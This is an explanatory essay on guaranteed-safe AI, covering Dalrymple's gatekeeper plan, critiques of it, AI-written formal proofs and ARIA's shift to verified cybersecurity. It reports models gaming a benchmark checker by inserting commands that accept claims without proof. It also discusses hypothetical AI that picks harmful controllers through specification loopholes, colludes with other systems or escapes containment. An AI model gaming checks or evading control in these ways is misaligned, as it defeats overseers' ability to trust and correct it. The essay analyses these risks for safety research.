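The second proof took about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it established was less than five percentage points lower. But the proofs that took the least computation established much lower accuracies. One that used a standard matrix approximation for part of the network proved an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent, while random guessing would achieve about 1.6 per cent.

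The bounds became weak because the explanation left out small effects in the networks that looked like noise. If 100 such effects each push the result up or down by 0.01 at random, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof cannot rely on this randomness, so it has to cover the case where they all push the same way, which gives a total of 1. The problem gets worse as a network's parts feed into one another. Gross and colleagues, whose networks had only one layer, identify it as a key obstacle.

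The theorem is also about average accuracy. A bound of 95.31 per cent allows the network to be wrong on about 787,000 inputs, and an adversary would look for those. For safety, the bound would have to hold for the worst input.

Later researchers continued the work as a way of testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), describes how the method turns any explanation of a network's mechanism into a bound on the network's performance. The bound is tight and the proof short if the explanation is accurate, but the bound is poor if the explanation merely sounds right. This test is useful to people who study networks, even if nobody ever proves that a large network is safe.

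Dalrymple expected a verifier to prove things about a whole network even if no human could understand how the network worked. Gross and colleagues, however, found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. Both can be right if an AI supplies the understanding, because a mistake in its explanation would weaken the bound without making it false. But the AI would have to understand the network almost completely, or the parts it couldn't explain would make the bound useless.

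### Certificates that a second network supplies

To know what will happen to the tank over a whole day, an engineer needs a proof about long sequences of steps, not just a bound on the pump's speed. The tank's certificate in the earlier example was a score that never rose on average, which showed that an overflow was unlikely. If the score has to fall at every step, the engineer can also prove that something good will eventually happen.

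Suppose a chip gives three users turns in the order 1, 2, 3, and each turn lasts 4 ticks of the chip's clock. To prove that user 3 always gets a turn, the designer can define a score for the other users' turns. The score is the number of ticks left in the current turn, plus 4 if user 2's turn has not started. When user 1's turn begins, the score is 4 + 4 = 8. It falls by 1 with every tick and cannot go below 0, so user 3 waits at most 8 ticks.

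The proof needs to consider only one tick at a time. If each turn lasted four billion ticks, a simulation would take eight billion steps to reach user 3, but the proof would stay the same length. If a faulty design let user 1 interrupt when user 2 had two ticks left, the score would jump from 2 back to 8, and the checker would reject the certificate.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces such scores to two older traditions. Computer scientists use ranking functions to show that a program will finish. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system will settle. They usually build these functions by hand from the physics, often as a kind of energy. For a complicated system, people may be unable to guess a suitable formula, so researchers now train a second neural network to supply the score.

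*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) applied this to chip designs. The method runs a design at random many times and trains a network to give scores that fall as required. A separate program, a satisfiability solver, then searches for any case in which the score does not fall as required. If it proves there is none, the design meets its specification in every possible run, including those that never occurred in training. On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed the best academic and commercial tools, even though the chip industry had spent decades developing such software.

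Engineers can also use a suitable score to show that a controller reaches its goal and avoids danger when chance plays a part. Suppose a delivery robot starts with a score of 2. No score is negative, every dangerous state has a score of at least 100, and the robot's score falls by at least 0.1 a step on average until it reaches its goal or a dangerous state. The trip then lasts at most 2 / 0.1 = 20 steps on average, and the chance that it ends in danger is at most 2 / 100, or 2 per cent.

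The solver's result does not depend on the scoring network being trustworthy. But if the robot's controller is also a neural network, the verifier has to cover every possible step through the controller, the world model and the scoring network. Checking an untrusted AI's output can be much harder than multiplying two factors. Kolly and Segerie suggested building on COOL-MC, a tool that can prove properties of AI agents trained to play Atari games. Giacobbe's chips were easier in another respect, because a chip design is already a complete formal description of what must be verified.

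### What if the search for a proof is itself dangerous?

These methods partly answer the evasion claim, since they let people use an AI's work without trusting the AI. A comment on the Open Agency Architecture, apparently by Soares, examines how far this can go by restating Dalrymple's plan with a test task. The task is to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate with no other large effect on the world. People would write a world model that covered everything from quantum chemistry to plates. An untrusted AI would then look for a policy and a proof that, under every model in the credal set, the policy would very probably do the task and nothing else.

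The commenter named two "obvious difficulties". The policy would probably have to be highly capable, so finding it may be "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI". And an AI that could find it would be "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The commenter still thought a logical statement whose proof solved such a task would be valuable, even if the statement could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

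Adversarial pressure can be a problem even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a million controllers meet the specification, and one of them uses a loophole to harm people. An engineer picking at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the harmful one, but a hostile AI that knew about the loophole could choose it every time. The verifier would correctly accept the certificate, because the harmful controller does meet the specification.

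Dalrymple replied to these worries by pointing to methods like branch and bound, where clever choices affect how fast the verifier finds a bound but not whether the bound is correct. He thought AI systems that could only suggest such choices would have little opportunity to coordinate or seek power. This is a strong answer to the fear that an AI could get a false theorem accepted, but it does not address an AI that chooses among true theorems. His later idea of requiring proof that a solution is the only acceptable one would address that problem, but only for tasks that have a single acceptable solution.

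As another defence, Dalrymple proposed that developers discard the AI systems that helped to write the world model, then train a new policy that knew nothing about the world except what was in the model. Such a policy could not deliberately exploit an effect like Rowhammer if the model left it out. He acknowledged that the policy might deduce the real laws from flaws in a theory, but he expected few such flaws.

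However, Kolly and Segerie describe a version of the plan in which pretrained language models provide the first ideas for the policy, so that the new AI doesn't start from scratch. Those models would have been trained on text about the real world, which might well cover Rowhammer. Developers would have to choose between a slower search and a policy that may reflect knowledge missing from the world model.

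In a 2022 survey of alignment research, Soares named a "hard bit" that he thought most proposals neglected. He expected an AI's abilities to increase sharply at some point, while the properties that had kept it aligned would probably break. A proof about a finished controller avoids part of this problem, because the verifier examines the controller after training and the proof will fail if the controller violates the specification. But the AI that searches for the controller would have no such proof, so people would have to rely on the secure facility to contain it.

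### Drexler's answer and the stopgap

Soares warned that Drexler's AI services would be either too weak to matter or in need of full alignment. He also said that Drexler was trying to get around the central problems instead of solving them, by having people and narrow AI services carry out the pivotal act. Dalrymple quoted this under his own proposal, next to an imitation of Soares that he had generated with GPT-3.5.

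Drexler addressed his reply to "GTP-Nate", apparently mistaking Soares's own words for the imitation. He said the criticism confused his model of AI services with a separate argument about collusion, which did not assume that the AI systems had limited intelligence. He argued that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to keep colluding under conditions that developers could easily arrange, such as having many independent systems look for faults in the same plan.

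If Drexler is right, Soares's dilemma is less serious, because people could use highly capable AI without aligning every system. Dalrymple found the argument convincing but thought it required careful design and a large number of systems. He agreed with Yudkowsky that collusion between only two unconstrained systems would become almost certain as they became more intelligent. A proof checker's correctness does not depend on whether AI systems collude, but people might need rival AI systems to find loopholes in a specification.

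Dalrymple largely accepted the charge of evasion, since he meant his plan only as a stopgap and agreed that people would eventually have to solve the harder problem. Kolly and Segerie give his analogy for why a limited specification might be enough for a while: someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. They report that he hoped to find conditions that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until something better was available, and they warn that relying on such conditions for decades could be risky.

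A stopgap has to be ready in time and do enough to be worth having. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* says the plan needs AI that is already more than capable of publishing papers at leading machine-learning conferences, the point at which it expects AI to begin improving itself. It also expects that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year during the work. The plan therefore depends on capable AI from an early stage, and people would have to control that AI before they had any of the defences it was supposed to help them build.

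Dalrymple thought the most likely way for the method to fail was that the AI would do nothing, because no useful action passed the check. He expected some ambitious tasks to be possible, such as building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or damaging existing structures, and that speak to people only from a strict script. But he conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period. A reviewer of the plan found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory.

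Joe Collman, in a reply to Dalrymple, saw a more general conflict. If an AI can help in ways nobody had considered, it can probably also do harm in ways nobody had considered. A specification strict enough to prevent the harm would tend to rule out the help as well. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak for a pivotal use. The conflict is less of a problem for solar panels, where people already know what help they want.

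Dalrymple now seems less convinced that a stopgap is necessary. Vendrov reports in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that Dalrymple has moved strongly away from believing in existential risk from AI, because current models appear to have learned a natural concept of goodness. If so, he has changed his mind about the danger, but that doesn't show whether his method would have worked.

### The missing toy example

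The commenter who restated the plan also asked for a small working example to show whether anyone can choose a credal set pessimistic enough to expose a hostile policy but not so pessimistic that every useful policy fails.

Suppose an AI has to clear a blocked water pipe. A plan passes if, in every model, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of success and at most a 1 per cent chance of harm. The credal set contains two models, which disagree about whether a solvent is poisonous:

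| Plan | Lowest chance of success | Chance of harm, Model 1 | Chance of harm, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a brush | 95% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Use the solvent | 99% | 0% | 30% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the brush passes. An AI that secretly wanted to poison the water could not get the solvent approved, however clever it was. But the solvent would have passed if the engineers had left out Model 2, and nothing would have passed if they had added a model in which the brush had a 5 per cent chance of bursting the pipe.

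This example is too easy, because whoever wrote Model 2 already suspected the solvent. In a convincing example, the credal set would expose tricks its writers had not thought of. The commenter also expected such an example to reveal a new and milder kind of optimisation, in which the AI neither keeps looking for improvements nor stops at a threshold. Dalrymple said such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate.

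The supporter who complained two years later about the lack of a prototype had hoped for something like an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a video game with this kind of uncertainty built in. He thought that if it was really simple, someone should have made it by then. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy had no idea what the phrase could mean, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Another reviewer said that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations. He expected prototypes to fail, and saw their likely failure as a reason to try them sooner.

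ARIA later invited proposals for small, self-contained prototypes of the whole workflow. According to a comment on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, the call cited an existing example and asked for more advanced environments, such as Atari games. So at least a small demonstration existed by then, but nobody in these discussions could point to the example that the original comment had asked for. An Atari game would usefully test whether the verifier can cope with a larger environment. However, its rules are completely known, so a prototype would have to hide some of them from the modellers to test whether a credal set can protect people from what the modellers have left out.

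## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

The case for GS AI depends heavily on a forecast that AI would make formal proofs easy to produce. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed finding proofs as one of the hard parts of their plan, and Dalrymple thought powerful AI would have to help. By late 2026 the forecast had largely come true for mathematics and for some properties of software.

### Proof by hand

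seL4 is the standard example of how much work proof took before AI. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, proved that 7,500 lines of its C code do what their specification requires. The proof, which did not cover the assembly code or the code that starts the system, took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of C.

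Estimates of the total effort range from about 20 to 27 person-years, depending on what they include. About 12 person-years went into the proof of the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Counting only the kernel proof, the team verified fewer than three lines of C per person per working day. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take 1,600 person-years to verify.

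In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, blamed the cost of verification mainly on handwritten proofs. He calculated that seL4 had cost much less than other software built to very high reliability standards, and only two to three times as much as ordinary software of the same kind. So verification was affordable for a small, critical program even before AI could help, but few companies had a reason to pay for it.

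DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such software could withstand attack. Its HACMS programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified flight-control software for several aircraft, including a helicopter that can carry a pilot. Expert red teams failed to break the software, as Nora Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

HACMS is useful evidence on the in-principle claim, because the red teams were free to exploit anything the proofs had left out. Their failure suggests that a careful model of a computer can be good enough to keep out skilled human attackers. HACMS is weaker evidence about superhuman attackers, and its proofs covered the software but not physical factors such as the weather or the rotor blades.

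### Writing code to a specification

In *Prediction* (late 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to transform the economics of verification. He argued that language models suit the work of writing proofs because their fabrications do little harm there. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Tegmark's group had just measured how well this worked. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. One task is to add two binary numbers, each written as a list of digits with the ones digit first. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum. For example, 1, 1, 0 (three) plus 1, 0, 1 (five) must give 0, 0, 0, 1 (eight). A model has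 to write the addition routine and prove that it works for lists of any length.

On most tasks each model had five attempts, and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers tested nine models:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the proof tool Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to automatic solvers. The models found Verus harder than Dafny, partly because Verus checks machine arithmetic, in which a number can grow too large for the memory allotted to it. In Lean the models had to supply more of the proof, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models were trained more on mathematical theorems than on programs. The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, 41.8 per cent of which were solved by at least one model.

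These scores overstate what the models achieved. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. In those cases the model proved something other than what the task's designers intended. Most tasks also needed fewer than 100 lines of code, so the benchmark did not test whether models could verify a large system.

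Some models also inserted commands that tell the checker to accept a claim without proof. The researchers wrote a filter to catch these commands and stopped the models from editing the specification. Dalrymple was right that a kernel is hard to cheat, but people also have to guard everything around it.

Progress was fast on an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the code already existed and the model only had to complete the proof. The best model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later. At least one model succeeded on each of 96 per cent of the programs, but that figure combines several models' results, so 89 is the fairer comparison with 68.

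Newer results depend on how the models are used. Without extended reasoning, later models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors on part of the Lean benchmark. Agents, which can work for hours and consult the checker at every step, have improved much more. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at Galois found that Anthropic's agent Claude Code could complete many complex steps of a proof but still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

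By 2026, Claude Code had high success rates on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. The nine models in the vericoding study had together solved only 8 per cent of the tasks drawn from CLEVER. Claude Code also wrote specifications from English descriptions, and evaluators judged 98.8 per cent of these specifications arguably valid.

Agents can also write and verify whole programs. The blog kirancodes describes ten agents that did this in Lean for a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Users care about this property most, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

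### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to software that people already use. They started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Google runs such tests on open-source software through its OSS-Fuzz project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned the fuzz tests into proofs.

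A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because it defines how to call the library and what counts as a failure. The researchers compiled each test together with its library and asked Claude to prove that the resulting program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Such a proof rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of any checks the programmers had written into the code. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits. The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

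Claude completed proofs for 239 tests across 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks and that the guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that the chosen tests call.
- It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, so it does not cover faults that occur when two parts of a program change the same data at once.
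- It assumes a particular model of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory.
- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few personal computers use.

The limit on input size can matter too. The smallest list that crashed TimSort had 67,108,864 entries, which would take up more than 64 megabytes even at one byte each. A proof that covered only inputs up to 64 megabytes would have been correct for a program that read a list and sorted it with TimSort, but it would have missed the bug.

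Claude also found and patched bugs during the work. In those cases the proof applies only to the patched library, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

The few weeks spent on 123 libraries are not directly comparable with the 25 person-years spent on one kernel, because the theorems are very different. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what it is supposed to do, which required a detailed specification of its behaviour. Claude proved that programs do not crash, so almost the same specification works for every library, but a library that returned the wrong answer could still pass.

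Many serious faults do not cause a crash. Suppose a file-sharing program lets one customer open another customer's documents. It makes no memory errors and finishes normally, but it has broken a rule that its designers may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone would have to write down the rule a logic bug breaks before a proof could exclude it.

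Claude's proofs were also very long. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines of Rocq, about 5,000 times the length of the original seL4 proof. No team of people could write or read that much, but Rocq's kernel can check it. Keles thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream, but is not very confident in a system just because someone has verified it, since verified systems still have bugs.

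Other teams have removed the restriction to RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most personal computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says x86 instructions are notably harder to model. The team verified the compiled program instead of its source code, so the result holds even if the compiler has bugs. They used leading AI models guided by human experts.

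### Signal

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, is a more demanding test because its users need much more than software that does not crash. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, cites the Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project as an example of current efforts to verify a major application end to end. Several members of the foundation also worked with Tegmark on the vericoding benchmark.

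Signal Shot was still under way in August 2026. That November, a separate team at Google published proofs about libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system with three parts:

1. An AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model describes what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the type of processor in most phones.
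3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it meets the approved specification.

The agents proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. These are properties of the protocol, the sequence of messages that two phones exchange. The Wi-Fi attack of 2017 succeeded even though researchers had separately proved the handshake and the encryption secure. The Google team connected its theorems about the protocol to the unmodified machine code, which nobody had done before for a widely used program of this kind.

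The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Readers can therefore ignore nearly all of what the AI wrote. But the trusted part is still about three times as long as all the C code in seL4, and a mistake in it could make the theorems misleading.

The proofs cover the library, not the whole app. Someone who looks over a user's shoulder or installs spyware on the phone can still read the messages.

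### Proofs too long to read

AI can now write even longer proofs in mathematics. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard began a project, planned to last several years, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed a full translation in 11 days, working largely by itself. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used what Anthropic describes as a general-purpose model and produced about six billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

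Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof that people understood. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no proof until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one found with Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers accepted it. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

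Lean also played a major part in September's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI stated its whole result in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

These results are the clearest confirmation so far that people can accept proofs from an AI they do not fully trust, as long as the theorem proved is the one they wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program verified that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard library of mathematics.

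Without such a comparison, a machine-checked proof can mislead. Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematics papers, or 13 per cent, did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. Mathematics is an easy case. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Such errors would be much harder to notice in a definition of harm.

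### What is still expensive

Finding proofs now takes much less work, and checking them already took little. The reduction is largest where someone has already written the specification, as with the Riemann hypothesis, or where one simple specification covers many programs, as with the fuzz tests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such services, but the Signal project supports their view, since people still guided its specifications while AI agents found the proofs alone.

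The CLEVER results suggest that AI can help with specifications too. But those problems are short, and a programmer can tell whether a specification is right. AI has not settled which baseline to use for an insulin pump, or whether an advertisement violates anyone's boundaries.

World models have changed least. All the software projects needed a model of a processor, which is unusually easy to build because the manufacturer publishes what every instruction is supposed to do, and engineers can check the model by running the same program on it and on a real chip. Hospitals and economies have no equivalent specification. An AI could draft a model of either, but people would have to gather data to test it, and faster proofs do not shorten a clinical trial or the season it takes to record electricity demand.

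Suppose a grid operator wants a verified battery controller, and its engineers expect to spend two years on the model and specification and eight years on the proof. If AI finds the proof in two weeks, the project takes a little over two years instead of ten. That could make an impractical project practical, but an even better prover could save at most another two weeks.

AI has not made it easy to prove things about the most capable AI systems either. The theorems above all concern mathematics or ordinary programs, and none of them limits what Claude itself might do. Researchers have proved robustness properties for image classifiers and average accuracy for tiny transformers. For a large language model, part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which theorem to prove, and a better prover would not solve that problem.

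This matters less for Dalrymple's plan than for a proposal to verify the AI directly, because his gatekeeper checks only what the AI produces. The software projects followed much the same pattern on a small scale, with an unverified AI, a fixed specification and a trusted checker. They lacked only his plan's model of the physical world.

### Less work and less time

The falling cost of proof weakens one of MIRI's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the probable cost as a reason not to insist on a proof of safety, but the cost of the proof itself now looks like a much smaller obstacle. The speed of the change is also a reason to be cautious about technical forecasts in general. In 2025, most of the vericoding tasks in Lean were not solved by any of the nine models, and a year later AI was writing millions of lines of valid Lean in under two weeks.

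The timing claim, however, is about the understanding that alignment requires, and MIRI's staff said in 2016 that design was a greater challenge than verification. So far, AI has mainly reduced the work of verification. This weakens the timing claim only if people can use proofs to control dangerous AI without first solving the design problem, as Dalrymple hoped they could.

The cost of proof also fell because AI became more capable, and more capable AI brings the danger closer. Claude, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model rather than a specialised prover, and similar models are good at breaking into computers. Ammann notes in her SoTA Letters article that Anthropic's models reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel that had been missed since 2003 and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system. She expects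 such models to help attackers and defenders about equally at finding bugs, but defenders also need time to install the repairs. This is partly why ARIA turned to cybersecurity.

Supporters of GS AI gain time overall only if AI shortens their work by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose a guarantee for powerful AI needs ten years of work on proofs followed by five on models and specifications, and dangerous AI is nine years away. The guarantee would arrive six years too late. If better AI cuts the proofs to one year but also means dangerous AI is only five years away, the guarantee would take six years and arrive one year too late.

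In this example, which uses invented numbers, the supporters are better off than before but still miss the deadline. Speeding up the proofs alone would no longer be enough, because even if proofs were instant, the modelling would take five years and leave no time to spare. AI would also have to speed up the modelling, and people would have to audit the results quickly enough to keep up.

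## Why did the Safeguarded AI programme change course?

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the largest award in its Safeguarded AI programme, the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning. Applications were about to close. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he already thought it more likely than not that he would choose nobody. It had not occurred to him to call off the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The money went to the programme's software tools instead, and over the next few months ARIA changed most of its other plans:

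| Date | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dalrymple stops the machine-learning competition | £18m, moved to tools |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of cyber-physical applications | £8.4m in the original plan |
| By May 2026 | Nora Ammann succeeds Dalrymple as director | |
| 20 May 2026 | ARIA publishes a new thesis and a call for cybersecurity projects | £20m |
| Later in 2026 | ARIA backs eight cybersecurity projects | £22m |
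| End of 2027 | The programme is due to end | |

Nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, had been working on cyber-physical applications since April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In these applications, software controls physical equipment, such as a power grid. ARIA let all nine teams finish their first phase and considered extensions for a few. It did not change its existing contracts for tools. Ammann, the new director, had helped run the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser, so the change of director did not bring a rival plan.

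ARIA says it changed the programme because the most capable AI models improved faster than it had expected, high-risk AI became openly available, and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers seemed less likely than before.

### Faster progress

Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at the time, so he was reacting to a run of four or five models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same in its tests. Ammann (2026) gives a later example in the new thesis. Claude Opus 4.6, working on its own, rewrote a 16,000-line set of programs for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

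The £18 million would have paid a dedicated team to develop the AI skills the programme needed, including modelling, finding proofs and training controllers. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of these skills "by default". He was right about proofs within a year. A team that began work in 2026 would have struggled to build a better prover than the commercially available models. But the cancelled work also included training a controller for a power grid and certifying it against a model of the grid. The proofs of 2026 concern mathematics and software, so they are weaker evidence that general-purpose models will soon be able to do this.

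The decision also affects who will control these skills. Dalrymple had wanted the funded organisation to keep its methods secret to prevent misuse. ARIA now hopes that AI companies will train their models on its open-source tools, since those companies are always looking for difficult new tasks. This costs ARIA much less than training its own models would. If it works, the skills will appear in commercial models, with whatever safeguards the companies choose.

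Faster progress also left less time, and Dalrymple said the programme had to make an impact sooner. He said that work on information technology produces results more quickly. A security team can attack a new version of a piece of software within weeks, while engineers who model a grid may have to wait until winter to learn whether they predicted demand in a cold spell correctly.

### When anyone can run the model

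Companies usually let customers send a powerful model almost any request. ARIA says the applications were meant to show that companies could take a safer approach by offering systems with quantitative guarantees instead. The plan relied on the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI", meaning AI that can do serious harm as well as good, might not become openly available. ARIA says rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis, though its announcement does not name a particular model.

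Suppose ten companies have models that can break into a hospital's computers. Nine put their models behind gatekeepers, and the tenth publishes its model for anyone to download. An attacker will use the tenth model, so the other nine companies' guarantees, though valid, don't protect the hospital. Verified software on the hospital's own computers would help wherever the attacker's AI came from.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expected someone to run hostile AI, and they wanted to put proof checkers into the machines an attacker would need. ARIA now wants to verify the target machines instead, which does not require every manufacturer in the world to take part.

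Open release of AI models is a good reason to doubt that gatekeepers alone could protect the public, but it doesn't affect whether a guaranteed grid controller would work. Such a controller would be just as useful to a grid operator that wants to save money without causing blackouts, even if dangerous models were widespread. But the applications had lost much of their strategic purpose, and ARIA thought it could do more good elsewhere.

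### Less hope of an agreement

Dalrymple's strategy depended on an agreement to use superhuman AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that a timely consensus has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The thesis gives no separate evidence that consensus is less likely, but the other two reasons make it plausible, since faster progress leaves less time to negotiate and open release means more parties would have to agree.

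Dalrymple's game theory shows why the number of developers matters. With his hopeful payoffs, a developer does better to accept the restrictions only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that its rival will accept them too. Suppose it has nine rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting, and that one refusal is enough to restart the race. The chance that all nine accept is 0.9^9, or about 39 per cent, which is below the 57 per cent threshold, so the developer should refuse.

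ARIA gave up on reaching a timely consensus before it had finished a demonstration, so nobody knows whether a working grid controller would have changed governments' minds.

MIRI proposes halting progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This would also need an international agreement, and shorter timelines and open release make that harder too. Developers would lose more from a halt than from gatekeepers, because they could not profit from superhuman AI at all. But governments could agree to a halt without first deciding which harms to put in a specification. Either agreement would also need a way to find hidden systems, which certificates do not provide.

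### From restricting AI to hardening software

ARIA originally planned to put an autonomous AI system with a quantitative guarantee to work in some critical physical setting. The new plan has a different immediate purpose:

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A powerful AI's own actions | Attacks by people who use AI |
| Main job for AI | Train a controller and prove it safe | Write software and prove it secure |
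| What people must model first | A physical system and its surroundings | A program and the computer that runs it |
| Who must cooperate | Governments and AI companies | Organisations that install the software |

Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a verified firewall, a device that decides which messages may enter a network. Power grids and water systems once used dedicated wires for their control signals, but many of these signals now travel over the internet.

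A water company might put a firewall in front of a pumping station, with a specification that allows a message through only if it carries a valid digital signature from the control room and has not arrived before. A proof that the firewall meets this specification would cover every possible message, including those designed by a superhuman AI. To get a prohibited message through, the AI would have to break the signature scheme or find something the proof left out, such as a fault in the chip. But it could also trick an employee into sending a harmful command with a valid signature, which the firewall would correctly let through.

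In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA therefore limits its main claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to a computer. This excludes attacks that rely on tricked employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA argues that defenders have the natural advantage against pure cyber attacks, because an attacker has to make a program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers have correctly specified the acceptable behaviour and proved that the program keeps to it, ARIA says, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

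ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. That value assumes that few attackers would change their methods. If 35 of every 100 successful attacks were pure cyber, and 20 of those attackers switched to deceiving employees and succeeded, a perfect defence against pure cyber attacks would reduce the total by 15 rather than 35.

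The funded teams work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks a team builds and verifies a piece of software while an independent red team watches. The red team then spends a week trying to break it, and in the last week the builders study the results and choose their next target. A team working from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 could complete eight cycles. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

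ARIA included the red team because a specification may be incomplete and a system may depend on assumptions that fail in use. The red team's reports should provide evidence on how much the in-principle claim matters in practice. However, builders can choose a new target in every cycle, so some systems may face only a week of attack, and surviving that is much less reassuring than surviving years of attempts by a determined government.

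The eight projects range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. Containment is closest to the original plan because it limits what an untrusted AI can do. It is also much easier to specify than harm. A proof might show that an agent can never open a file outside one folder, but not whether what the agent writes inside that folder is dangerous.

In SoTA Letters, Ammann compares the effort to programmers' work before 2000, when many computers stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Thousands of teams prevented a disaster by fixing their software in advance. Ammann acknowledges that nobody knows when the new danger will arrive. It also differs from the millennium bug because attackers can search for systems that people forgot to fix.

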